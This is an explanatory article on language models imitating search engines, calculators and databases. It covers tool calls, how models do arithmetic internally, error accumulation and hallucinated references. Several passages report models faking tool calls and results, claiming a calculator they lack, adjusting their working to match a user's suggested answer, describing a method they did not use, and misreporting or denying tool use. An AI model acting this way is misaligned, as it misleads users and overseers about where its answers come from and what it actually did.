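# Language models that play the role of a search engine, calculator or database

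## What does it mean for a language model to play a tool's role?

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude use these models, and people now bring them questions they once took to search engines, calculators and databases. Those three are *tools*, programs outside the language model that return results by a fixed procedure. A chat system can run a tool and pass on the result. A model *plays a tool's role* when it generates text in the form of a tool's output while no tool runs, and this text can look identical on the screen to a real result.

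In a well-known demonstration from early December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, Jonas Degrave typed "I want you to act as a Linux terminal," an idea that came from Frederic Besse. A terminal is a window in which the user types commands and the computer prints the results. The prompt asked for only the printed output, with no explanations. According to Degrave's account on engraved.blog, ChatGPT listed the contents of a home directory, accepted a new file of jokes and displayed the jokes when Degrave opened the file. It also printed the correct result of a short program to compute the first ten prime numbers. The simulated machine had no graphics processor, but it had a working internet connection. Degrave used it to visit ChatGPT's web address and found a language model named Assistant, which answered questions.

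None of these files, program runs or web pages existed. Hackaday's *A VM in an AI* (2022) described a "complete Linux virtual machine within the model's synthetic imagination". This slightly overstates what ChatGPT did, since a real virtual machine reproduces a computer's behaviour by exact rules. In *Building A Virtual Machine inside ChatGPT* (2022), the programmer Simon Willison wrote more plainly that Degrave had got ChatGPT to hallucinate the replies to its web requests.

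The prime-number program in Degrave's post was inefficient and took about 30 seconds on Degrave's laptop, while ChatGPT gave the answer in about ten. A faster computer could explain the gap, but so could a model that only had to write out ten numbers. ChatGPT also listed version 1.12.1 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, as installed on the imaginary machine. That version came out in August 2022, and Degrave understood ChatGPT's training data to end in September 2021. No program had looked up the version number. Perhaps the training data included some later text, or perhaps ChatGPT gave a plausible next number in a familiar series.

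### How the text comes about

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the underlying machinery. The model takes the text so far, which they call the context, and computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. In symbols, the model is a conditional distribution

$$P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$$

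where $w_1 \ldots w_n$ are the tokens already in the context. Software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the context and repeats the process. Two additions turn this into a chat system: software that alternates the user's text with the model's, and an opening passage, usually hidden from the user, that describes the assistant the model is to portray. Developers then train the model further so that its replies are helpful and polite.

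The model can continue a terminal session convincingly without opening a file or fetching a page, because it was trained on web text full of manuals, tutorials and forum posts with such sessions pasted into them. After a command that asks for the current directory, a directory path is by far the most likely text. Degrave's joke file seemed to persist because the jokes were still a few lines up in the conversation, where the model could copy them.

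### Tool calls and retrieval

A model depends on other software for anything beyond its context and training. A *tool call* is a structured request that the model writes and the surrounding software, the *harness*, executes. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model can describe sending an email or updating a record, but only a tool can carry out these actions.

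A second guide, Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, follows one weather question through the whole exchange:

1. The developer's application sends the model the user's question, along with the description of a tool named get_weather that takes a location.
2. The model replies with a request that names the tool and gives the location as San Francisco.
3. The application runs the lookup and sends the result back as text: 15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy.
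4. The model, which now has that text in its context, writes a sentence about the weather for the user.

The guide's sample code doesn't call a weather service. It returns a fixed line of text, with a comment showing where the real lookup should go. The model's input would be the same if a real lookup returned that text, because the model receives the tool's description and the returned text but never the code that produces it. Any reliability the answer has must therefore come from the program that the developer puts in place of the fixed line.

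*Retrieval*, the fetching of stored documents or records in response to a query, also works through the prompt. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) explains that a system with retrieval finds documents that match the user's question, appends them to the prompt and asks the model to answer from them. The model still writes its answer token by token, but it has better material to continue from. A single sentence may mix content from the retrieved page with patterns learned in training.

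### From characters to instruments

Shanahan and colleagues proposed role play as a way to describe chat systems without attributing beliefs or intentions to them. A hidden passage at the start of the conversation describes a character, and the system continues the text with what such a character would most likely say. The researchers add that the model differs from an actor, who studies a part in advance, because its character is constrained only by the text so far.

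Shanahan and colleagues use the game of 20 questions as an example. When a chat system is asked to think of an object, it answers each yes-or-no question in a way that fits its earlier answers. When the player gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the player regenerates that last reply, the system sometimes names a different object that fits equally well, because it never had one in mind. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a system that wrote its choice in a hidden note at the start would behave differently, because its later answers would have a stored fact to match.

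The paper is about characters, but its argument also applies to tools. Degrave's prompt gave the model the part of a machine. A directory that nobody has listed yet is like the object in the model's game of 20 questions. It has no contents until someone enters a command to list them, and regenerating the reply could produce different files. A real disk already holds its files before anyone lists them, like a hidden note with the object's name written on it before the game starts.

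Playing a tool differs from improvising a character because facts outside the performance usually determine whether the tool's output is correct. An improvised character cannot be wrong about its own childhood, but a sum has one correct value, and a library catalogue either lists a book or does not. A model can therefore play a tool very well and still produce false output. Shanahan and colleagues give an example that applies equally to a played search engine and a played expert. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup may name France as champions, which is what a well-informed person would have said in 2018.

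*Role-Play with Large Language Models* deals with models before the further training that commercial products receive, and Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how that training affects their metaphor. Developers can, for example, train a model to reply that it has no terminal instead of imitating one. The role-play account is therefore better at explaining how the imitation is possible than at predicting when a given product will produce it. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) gives a similar explanation of how it is possible. It rejects the picture of a language model as a database that users query, and treats what looks like retrieval as prediction, and so as simulation.

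Researchers also give models a tool's role on purpose. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), one model plays a search engine and writes both useful and noisy documents so that another model can practise searching without a real engine. The simulated engine proved good enough for that purpose. The prompt in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) tells a model to simulate "realistic tool execution results" with concrete, specific data. Realistic, specific results are sensible in training, but they also make an unannounced imitation hard to spot.

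*OccuBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, gives a formal definition of such a simulator. In simplified notation, each tool call sets off one step:

$$(S, A) \longmapsto (S', R)$$

Here $A$ is the tool call and $R$ is the result the agent sees. $S$ is the state of the simulated system before the call, such as the number of seats left on a flight, and $S'$ is its state afterwards. The model works out both $S'$ and $R$ using a written description of the system. A real booking system stores the state in a database, but in the simulator the state exists only implicitly in the model's context, and the instructions have to specify that the number of seats falls after each booking.

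Earlier models had trouble tracking such a state. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) tested GPT-4 on text-based virtual environments and found that it predicted at most 59.9% of the non-trivial changes correctly. At that rate, if errors are independent, it would get ten such changes in a row right less than 1% of the time ($0.599^{10} \approx 0.006$). GPT-4 is long out of date, but errors compound in any simulator that makes mistakes and has no outside record to correct them.

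The forum post *Can LLMs Be Computers* describes how Percepta turned a model's weights into an interpreter for a standard kind of program code. This is an edge case of the definition, because the model follows a fixed procedure and is better described as containing a tool than as playing one.

### Three cases that look alike on screen

Suppose a chat window shows a command, a block of output and a sentence explaining it. This could have come about in three ways.

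**No tool is attached.** Degrave knew this was the case, but many users don't, like the lawyer who took ChatGPT for a search engine. A model can imitate the tool call as well as its result. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test with tasks that needed tools the model did not have, such as a shell or a database. Earlier Claude models often wrote both a fake call and a fake result. Mythos Preview more often stated that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

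**A tool is attached, and the answer reports its result.** By January 2026 ChatGPT could actually do much of what Degrave had it pretend to do. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, found that it ran real terminal commands in a container, a sealed-off computing environment on OpenAI's side. Willison found no documentation of the new features and had to work this out by experiment. By late August, according to a summary on news.baeke.info (2026) of a later post by Willison (2026), *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, the ordinary ChatGPT container could no longer install packages, while a separate paid product, ChatGPT Work, had real internet access. A user who knows which product they are using may therefore still not know which tools it has.

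**A tool is attached, but the model skips it or misreports its result.** Under Anthropic's default setting, Claude can call a tool or answer without one at each turn, although developers can require a call. The harness can also contribute to skipped calls. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined 13 agents, mostly built on models from 2024 and 2025, in a harness that ended the task as soon as it detected a line marked as the final answer. Some models wrote the tool call and the final answer in the same output. The harness accepted the answer without executing the call, so the reported result did not come from the tool. A harness that stopped the model after the call and waited for the result would have prevented this.

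A model can misreport a tool's result by changing a single word. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset for detecting such errors, gives an example in which a tool returns "Gonzaga" but the model answers "Miami". A model can also give the tool the wrong input. Anthropic warns that a model asked only "What's the weather?" may fill in New York as the location. The tool then runs properly and returns a real result for a question the user did not ask.

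People are poor at telling these cases apart when they see only the answer. Gurram had three annotators judge 100 runs, then compared their majority verdict with an automatic check of the logs, which could score 85 of the runs. The two disagreed on 18 runs. In eight of these, the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result, and the annotators accepted it. The annotators had a description of each task but not the correct values, though an ordinary user has no more information than that.

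Asking the model whether it used a tool is not a reliable check. One user's forum report, *Reproducible post-tool confabulation in the 2026 World Cup widget*, describes ChatGPT answering correctly from a sports tool and a web search, then denying that it had run the searches when asked whether this was a simulation. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that a model can deny real tool use as well as claim tool use that never happened. A *tool record*, a log that the harness writes and the model does not, is better evidence. Willison writes that ChatGPT can claim in its reply to have run a command, but it cannot fake the logs in its Activity panel.

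### What a real tool guarantees

A *guarantee* is a property that a tool's design ensures its outputs have. Search engines, calculators and databases differ a good deal in what they guarantee.

| Property | Search engine | Calculator | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the item | Each result stands for a page that the engine found; the page may have changed or gone since | The result is the value of the expression entered, within the device's precision | Each returned record was in the database when the query ran |
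| Provenance (a traceable link to the origin) | A web address for each result | The inputs and the rules of arithmetic, which anyone can apply again | A table and usually a key that identifies the record |
| Repeatability | Weak: the index and the ranking change | Same input, same output | Same query, same records, as long as nobody changes the data |
| Freshness | As of the engine's last visit to the page | Not applicable: sums do not age | As of the last saved change |
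| Completeness | None: the engine covers part of the web and shows the top of a ranking | The full answer to the expression entered | Every stored record that matches, but nothing that nobody entered |
| "Nothing found" or error | Possible, though engines often show near matches instead | An error for an impossible operation, such as division by zero | An empty result, or an error for a faulty query |

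A model playing a tool's role may produce text that meets any of the conditions in these rows, such as the name of a real book or a correct sum. But nothing in how it produces the text ensures this, and the text has the same form when it doesn't meet them.

Gurram's study includes a direct test of repeatability, a replay of 10,396 logged calls to simulated weather, medical and retail tools. These tools computed their outputs from the inputs alone, and every call returned the same result, apart from the running dates in forecasts. Gurram could not replay the calendar tool's calls this way because several sessions had been writing to one shared store, and even a real tool returns the same result only if its data have not changed.

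None of these guarantees ensures that the output is true. A search engine can return an inaccurate page, a database can return a birth date that a clerk mistyped, and a calculator can correctly answer a sum that the user entered wrongly. But the user has a way to find the error, because the address or key leads back to the page or entry that somebody wrote. An invented record has no such source to check. The guarantees also do not cover the sentence that a model writes afterwards, since the tool in the *ToolHACE* example had done its job once it returned "Gonzaga".

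The item in the last row of the table measurably affects what models write. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, to call tools that always failed. They counted the replies that either asserted a value the tool had not supplied or gave a false reason for withholding one. When the tool returned an explicit error, under a prompt like those in deployed products, the rate was 0.0%. When the tool reported success but had blacked out the requested value, the rate was 45.3%. The model had no usable value in either condition, but the tool reported this only in the first.

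## How can a model give the result of a sum or a program without running it?

A language model computes with a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Unlike a calculator, it has no circuit designed just for addition. To continue "36 + 59 =" correctly, the model has to give "95" a high probability, even if that sum never appeared in its training text. Training therefore favours weights that produce correct sums, and researchers have examined the internals of several models to see how they do this.

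These models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer has an *attention* part, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a part with thousands of simple units called *neurons*, which transforms the list at each token separately. The final list at the last token, here the equals sign, determines the probabilities for the next token. A model that answers a sum directly has to do all its arithmetic as the lists pass through these layers.

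### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They built a stand-in for the model out of *features*, units that each respond to a recognisable property such as "this number ends in 9", and recorded which features strengthened which others. The sum takes two paths at the same time:

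1. On one path, features respond to rough sizes. They combine "something near 36" with "something near 60" and activate a feature for sums near 92.
2. On the other path, features respond to exact last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 activates a feature that works like one entry in a memorised addition table, and this activates a feature for sums ending in 5.
3. Both paths raise the probability of the answers that fit them. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

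The rough estimate can be off by a few units and still lead to the right answer, because the nearest other candidates, 85 and 105, are ten away. An estimate below 90 would favour 85, so this method probably produces some errors of exactly ten. Children at school learn to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. Lindsey and colleagues found no such carrying step in Haiku, where the estimate of size replaces the carry.

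The same last-digit feature is also active in text that does not look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps to predict the year 1995. The volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding, 1959, ends in 9, so their sum ends in 5. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The swap is better evidence than the diagram of features because it changed the output of Haiku itself, while the diagram describes the stand-in. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, so the example shows one way a model can add, but not how often models add this way.

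### Clock hands and rules of thumb

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three openly available models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them correctly. Inside, they represent a number partly as a position on a line and partly as a set of angles, like the hands of several clocks. The hand with period $T$ goes round once every $T$ units, so its angle for a number $a$ is

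$$\theta_T(a) = 360^\circ \times \frac{a}{T}, \qquad T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles. For 36 + 59 the hands turn as follows, with full circles dropped:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
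| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The last two digits are 95 |

The slowest hand alone would be enough if the model could read it exactly, but neighbouring sums are only 3.6° apart on it. They are 36° apart on the hand with period 10, so that hand can be read correctly with much more noise.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this account with *activation patching*. They ran a model on one sum, stored its internal numbers, inserted them into a run on a different sum and measured how far the output moved towards the first answer. Inserting only a nine-part description of the line and angles moved the output almost as far as inserting the complete internal state. In GPT-J, attention in layers 9 to 14 mostly brings the two numbers' angles to the last token, layers 14 to 18 build the angles of the sum, and later layers turn these into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate exactly how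 the middle layers combine the angles. The account also explained less of the behaviour of Llama3.1-8B than of the other two models.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how single neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B contribute to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They describe a "bag of heuristics", a collection of unrelated rules of thumb. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns in the two numbers. Each raises the probability of 158 slightly, and together they make it the most likely answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce correct answers, and the researchers could match 91% of the most important neurons to a recognisable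 rule. They concluded that the models neither follow a robust algorithm nor recall memorised sums.

Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so their explanations have to fit the same mechanisms. Both found, as did the work on Haiku, that the model computes several partial results in parallel, some about the size of the answer and some about its remainder, and outputs the number that fits most of them. They disagree about whether this is one algorithm, partly because they describe it at different levels. For example, a neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 implements a rule of thumb, but its response also depends on the position of the clock hand with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that their method may be one of several that a model uses at once. All three studies are about short numbers and models from 2021 to 2024, and larger models may have learned other methods.

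### The model's account of its own method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. Its reply was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the features that produced 95 in that conversation were the same as before, with two parallel paths and no carry.

According to the researchers, a model learns to calculate and learns to explain in different ways. The training data contain many people's explanations of addition by carrying, so this kind of explanation is a likely continuation of the question "how did you get that?". No text describes the paths inside Haiku, which formed as training adjusted the weights. In the terms of the previous section, Haiku plays the part of a person explaining a sum. The method it describes is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but it isn't the one Haiku used.

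In a second example, Haiku was asked for the cosine of 23,423 and wrote that it was using a calculator, which it did not have. The trace showed no sign of a real calculation, although the method is too incomplete to rule one out. In another version, the user asked for five times the cosine and said they had got 4 by hand. Haiku then gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. When the researchers changed the user's figure, Haiku's written working changed to reach it. But for the square root of 0.64, the trace matched the written steps, and the answer stayed correct whatever the user suggested. A reader who saw only the text could not tell which of the three workings was genuine.

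### What writing out the steps changes

A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how long a calculation it can finish before writing the next token. Writing out the working gets around this limit, because each intermediate result becomes part of the context and the model can read it when producing later tokens. Once a model has written "carry 1", for example, the next digit can depend on those words, so the carry that Haiku wrongly reported can become a real step. Developers now train *reasoning models* to write such working before they answer, and products often hide it from the user.

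Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how much written working helps. Their task needs almost no knowledge. The prompt lists common words with a number for each, and the model has to keep a running total as the researchers name words one at a time. Without written working, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps. R1, the reasoning version of the same model, completed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432, and GPT-5 completed over 2,100.

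Every written step is still a prediction and can be wrong. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes Qwen3-8B, a small open model, multiplying 62 by 79 in the schoolbook layout. It correctly writes 9 × 62 = 558 and 70 × 62 = 4,340, then adds them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. Nothing in the neat layout shows that a digit in the last addition is wrong.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened before, and never corrects a mistake. The probability that all $n$ steps are right is then

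$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps right}) = p^n$$

With $p = 0.99$, ten steps succeed 90% of the time and 100 steps only 37% of the time. With $p = 0.999$, 100 steps succeed 90% of the time, and the success rate doesn't fall to 37% until 1,000 steps. Sinha and colleagues turn the formula round to find the length at which the success rate drops to one half:

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

This gives about 69 steps for $p = 0.99$ and about 693 for $p = 0.999$. Raising $p$ by less than one percentage point, which would barely show on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times as long.

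The formula is roughly accurate in at least one setting. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. A model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to choose each digit before writing the digits to its right, including any that affect it through a carry. The main risk of a carrying error is in columns that add up to 9 or 10, where a difference of one decides whether there is a carry. Bie and colleagues selected problems with exactly 15 such columns and counted how many a model got right before its first carrying error. The counts were often close to what would be expected if errors were independent and equally likely at each of these columns, though several models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last one.

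The steps that matter in this example are the risky columns, roughly a fifth of the total, so using a single $p$ for every column would be misleading. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) likewise finds that errors cluster where a carry is nearly ambiguous, and attributes them more to the structure of the problem than to chance. Accuracy also depends on how software splits up the digits. GPT-5 receives long numbers in groups of three digits, and Bie and colleagues found it more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

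Errors can also cause further errors. Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the conversation and scored each new step separately. The model made more new mistakes when its context contained more wrong totals. A model trained to continue text consistently with what came before may also continue a run of mistakes. Reasoning models were largely free of this effect. They can also notice and correct a mistake, which the formula does not account for.

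Uneven difficulty pushes the result the other way. Imagine that a model never errs on half of all problems and has $p = 0.98$ on the rest. Its average accuracy per step is still 0.99, but its success rate over 100 steps is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + 0.98^{100}\right) \approx 57\%$$

instead of 37%, because the mistakes are concentrated in problems that were likely to fail anyway. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, reports such bunching in practice: failures gather at a particular stage of a task, and signs of trouble precede them. The formula is a good guide to why long calculations are fragile and a poor one to the exact failure rate of a given model.

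### Multiplication without a tool in 2026

Newer models have already overcome some of the failures in long addition that Bie and colleagues recorded, and multiplication has improved just as fast. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test on a personal website, no model in May 2025 could multiply 987,654,321 by 123,456,789. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 multiplications right, including that one, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got 10. That problem is the hardest in the set, but it is a weak test of calculation because its digits run in sequence and the product may well appear in training text.

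In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave models 1,000 randomly generated multiplication problems, each with two four-digit numbers. The models saw ten solved examples and had to answer without written working. Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3% right, GPT-5.5 98.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 65.7% and GPT-5.2 33.2%. Baherwani and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these scores, because they could not control how each provider ran its model. The scores near 100% do show that some current models can multiply four-digit numbers without written working.

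Small models, which people can run on their own devices, still fail often, and their errors are hard to spot. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five of them 16,991 multiplications. Qwen3.5-2B answered 56.4% correctly, but only 26.5% when both numbers had three digits. Its wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1%. People often check a calculator result by asking whether it is about the right size, which catches a mistyped digit or a misplaced decimal point but not an error of 1%.

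When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit and the correct one were both odd or both even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. We would expect this if the model tracks whether a digit is odd or even separately from its exact value, as the clock hand with period 2 would allow. Llama and Gemma models of similar size did not show this pattern, so the explanation may not apply to other model families.

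A real tool removes most of these errors. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro added long numbers far more accurately when it could run short programs. It still made some mistakes because it answered without running a program or copied the result incorrectly.

### Predicting what a program prints

A program is also a series of small steps, and an *interpreter*, the software that carries them out, can record them. Suppose a program sets a total to 0, adds 3, 5 and 9 in turn, and prints the result. Its *execution trace*, a log of the values after each step, is 0, 3, 8, 17. A model asked what the program prints can write out this trace and give the last value. It can also skip the trace if the answer is familiar. For example, the first ten prime numbers, which ChatGPT printed in Degrave's imaginary terminal, appear in many texts.

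Ordinary training data contain a lot of program code but few traces, which are records of programs running. Meta therefore trained Code World Model, a model with 32 billion weights introduced in *CWM* (2025), on a large number of Python traces so that it could simulate a program step by step. Its developers also tested the effect of the traces on a smaller version with 8 billion weights, using CRUXEval, a set of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. According to *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), the traces raised the share of correctly predicted outputs from 44.6% to 73.9%. The model's score on repairing faults in real software hardly changed, going from 18.6% to 18.4%. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) extends this training to programs the model wrote itself, and finds that models can reliably predict the output of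 their own code.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* is itself a harder test from October 2026, with 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs and all tools switched off. For each case the models had to predict the final output for two inputs, one leading to a shorter run and one to a longer run. They also had to give the values of several variables at one point inside a loop, a part of the program that repeats, and again just after the loop. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest:

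| What the model had to predict | With high reasoning | With minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final output, shorter run | 93.0% | 46.2% |
| Final output, longer run | 77.0% | 32.9% |
| Variables inside the loop | 65.5% | 7.8% |
| Variables just after the loop | 63.5% | 12.6% |

An interpreter can't reach the final output without computing the values in between. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the right output more often than the right values, which suggests that it reached some outputs without working through all the steps. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the questions about variables required several values at once in a fixed format. Scores were also lower on longer runs, but length may not be the only cause, since a different input can also change which parts of the program run and how large the numbers get. On one complicated routine from a software library for analysing networks, GPT-5.6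 Sol answered 6 of 120 questions correctly and the other models answered none.

The short functions are no longer difficult when a model can run them. *Codoku* (2026) reports that the model GLM 5.2, working in a coding agent that could execute the programs, solved all 1,600 CRUXEval tasks, each within five minutes.

### Outputs that nobody can work out from the code

Some outputs depend on information that is not in the program or its input. If a program prints the result of a truly random die roll, no reasoning can predict it more than one time in six on average. A model playing the interpreter will still print a number from 1 to 6, but that number comes from the model's token probabilities, which may not give each face an equal chance. A thousand imitated rolls could therefore be badly skewed even though no single one looks wrong. The October 2026 test left out two Python programs because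 their output varied from run to run.

The same applies to a program that prints the current time, the contents of a file the model has not seen, or a remote server's reply. If the prompt doesn't supply the missing fact, the model can only produce a plausible value, as ChatGPT may have done with the PyTorch version number.

Ordinary programs compute most "random" numbers by a fixed procedure from a starting value called a seed, so anyone who knows both can in principle work the numbers out. In Python, that procedure scrambles a store of 624 numbers. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file, also follows from its input by fixed rules, but changing a single bit of the input changes about half the bits of the result. Here, estimating the likely size or last digit doesn't help a model, and one slip in a long written calculation makes the answer no better than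 a guess.

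## Why does a model without retrieval invent references and records?

A person's birthday or dissertation title can't be worked out from their name the way a sum can be worked out from its numbers. A model without retrieval can give such a fact only if training left a usable trace of it in the weights. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chat systems for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, which is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*. None searched the web. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". It named the right university, but its year was off by one. DeepSeek and Llama gave two other wrong titles and two wrong universities. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these *hallucinations*.

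### Facts in weights and rows in a database

A language model does not have separate entries as a database does, so software cannot look up, list or correct an entry, or report that one is missing. Every training text adjusts the same weights, and the model uses them to compute probabilities for the next token whether the prompt names a person mentioned in thousands of texts or one who does not exist.

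Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, proposed using language models as a source of facts. If a model could replace a *knowledge base*, a database of facts about people, places and things, nobody would have to build one. They gave models sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked the words that the models filled in. BERT-large, a Google model from 2018, did about as well as a knowledge base that other software had extracted from text known to contain the answers.

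*Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) argues that a language model cannot replace a knowledge base, mostly using questions to GPT-3 about the mathematician Alan Turing. Turing never married, and Wikidata, a public knowledge base, records this. GPT-3 completed "Alan Turing married" with "Sara Lavington", at a probability of 21%. It is hard to choose a probability below which a program should return "not found" instead of the model's answer. GPT-3 gave the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who is a citizen of France and the United States, a 67% probability of French citizenship, 26% of Canadian and very little of American. A cut-off of 20% would therefore accept Turing's marriage and LeCun's Canadian citizenship, which are both false, and reject LeCun's American citizenship, which is real.

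Nobody can list what a model has stored. To collect all 73 people who had won the Turing Award by 2021, a user would have to go far down GPT-3's ranked completions, where right and wrong names are mixed. When GPT-3 gave Warrington instead of Wilmslow as the town where Turing died, Razniewski and colleagues could only guess at the reason. They suggested news about a memorial plaque on Warrington Crescent in London as one possibility. In a database, a curator could find the faulty entry and change it. But databases have gaps too. The major knowledge bases did not record people's colleagues, while GPT-3 correctly named several of Turing's, and Wikidata lacked LeCun's American citizenship.

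What a model recalls from its weights also depends on how the question is phrased. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) lists studies in which models gave inconsistent answers when researchers reworded a question, negated it or changed singular to plural. Another study on the list attributes models' early success at recalling facts to names that make the answer easy to guess. For example, a model can score well by guessing Italy for everyone with an Italian-sounding name.

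Whether a model can recall a fact also depends on the direction of the question. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". It used invented celebrities so that no answer could come from earlier training. One training sentence, as quoted in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), was "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". A model that sees the sentence only in this order learns to continue from the name to the film but not from the film to the name, whereas a database can search the same row by either column.

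Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that the reversal curse remains even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, under which a few things come up very often and most hardly ever, so many rare facts may never appear in the opposite order. They found that training on every text a second time, with the words reversed but names kept intact, greatly improved answers to reversed questions. Researchers were still studying the reversal curse in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026).

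Newer chat models do have something closer to a "not found" message. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified internal features that detect whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. Tracing work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose addition the previous section described, found that in a chat, features for "can't answer" are active by default and features for familiar names suppress them. When a user asked which sport was played by Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, Haiku replied that it had no definitive record of such a person. When the researchers artificially switched on the features for known answers, Haiku named a seemingly random sport.

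This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. His name weakly activated the features for known names, and these held back the refusal without the check for a matching paper that a database would make.

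### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues give a statistical reason why training produces some errors of this kind even if every training text is correct. They compare writing statements with sorting them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them randomly chosen errors. A language model can sort the pile if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that, apart from small correction terms,

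$$\text{share of errors in what the model writes} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{share of the pile it sorts wrongly}$$

If nothing in the training data distinguishes some people's true birthdays from false ones, a model that sorts them into true and false does no better than chance and gets half wrong. When it writes birthdays for those people, nearly all of them will be wrong.

To put a number on this, Kalai and colleagues treat birthdays as *arbitrary facts*, which follow no pattern. Their key measure is the *singleton rate*, the share of birthday statements in the training data that are about a person whose birthday appears only once. Suppose the data contain ten birthday statements, with five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about two unknown people. Two of the ten statements are singletons, so the rate is 20%.

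The singleton rate matters because of an estimate that goes back to Turing. The share of items that occur exactly once in a large sample predicts how often the next item will be new. If 20% of the statements so far concern people who appear once, roughly 20% of further statements will concern people who have not appeared at all. The model may well remember every singleton correctly. Its unavoidable errors come from questions about the people who are missing. The full bound is

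$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

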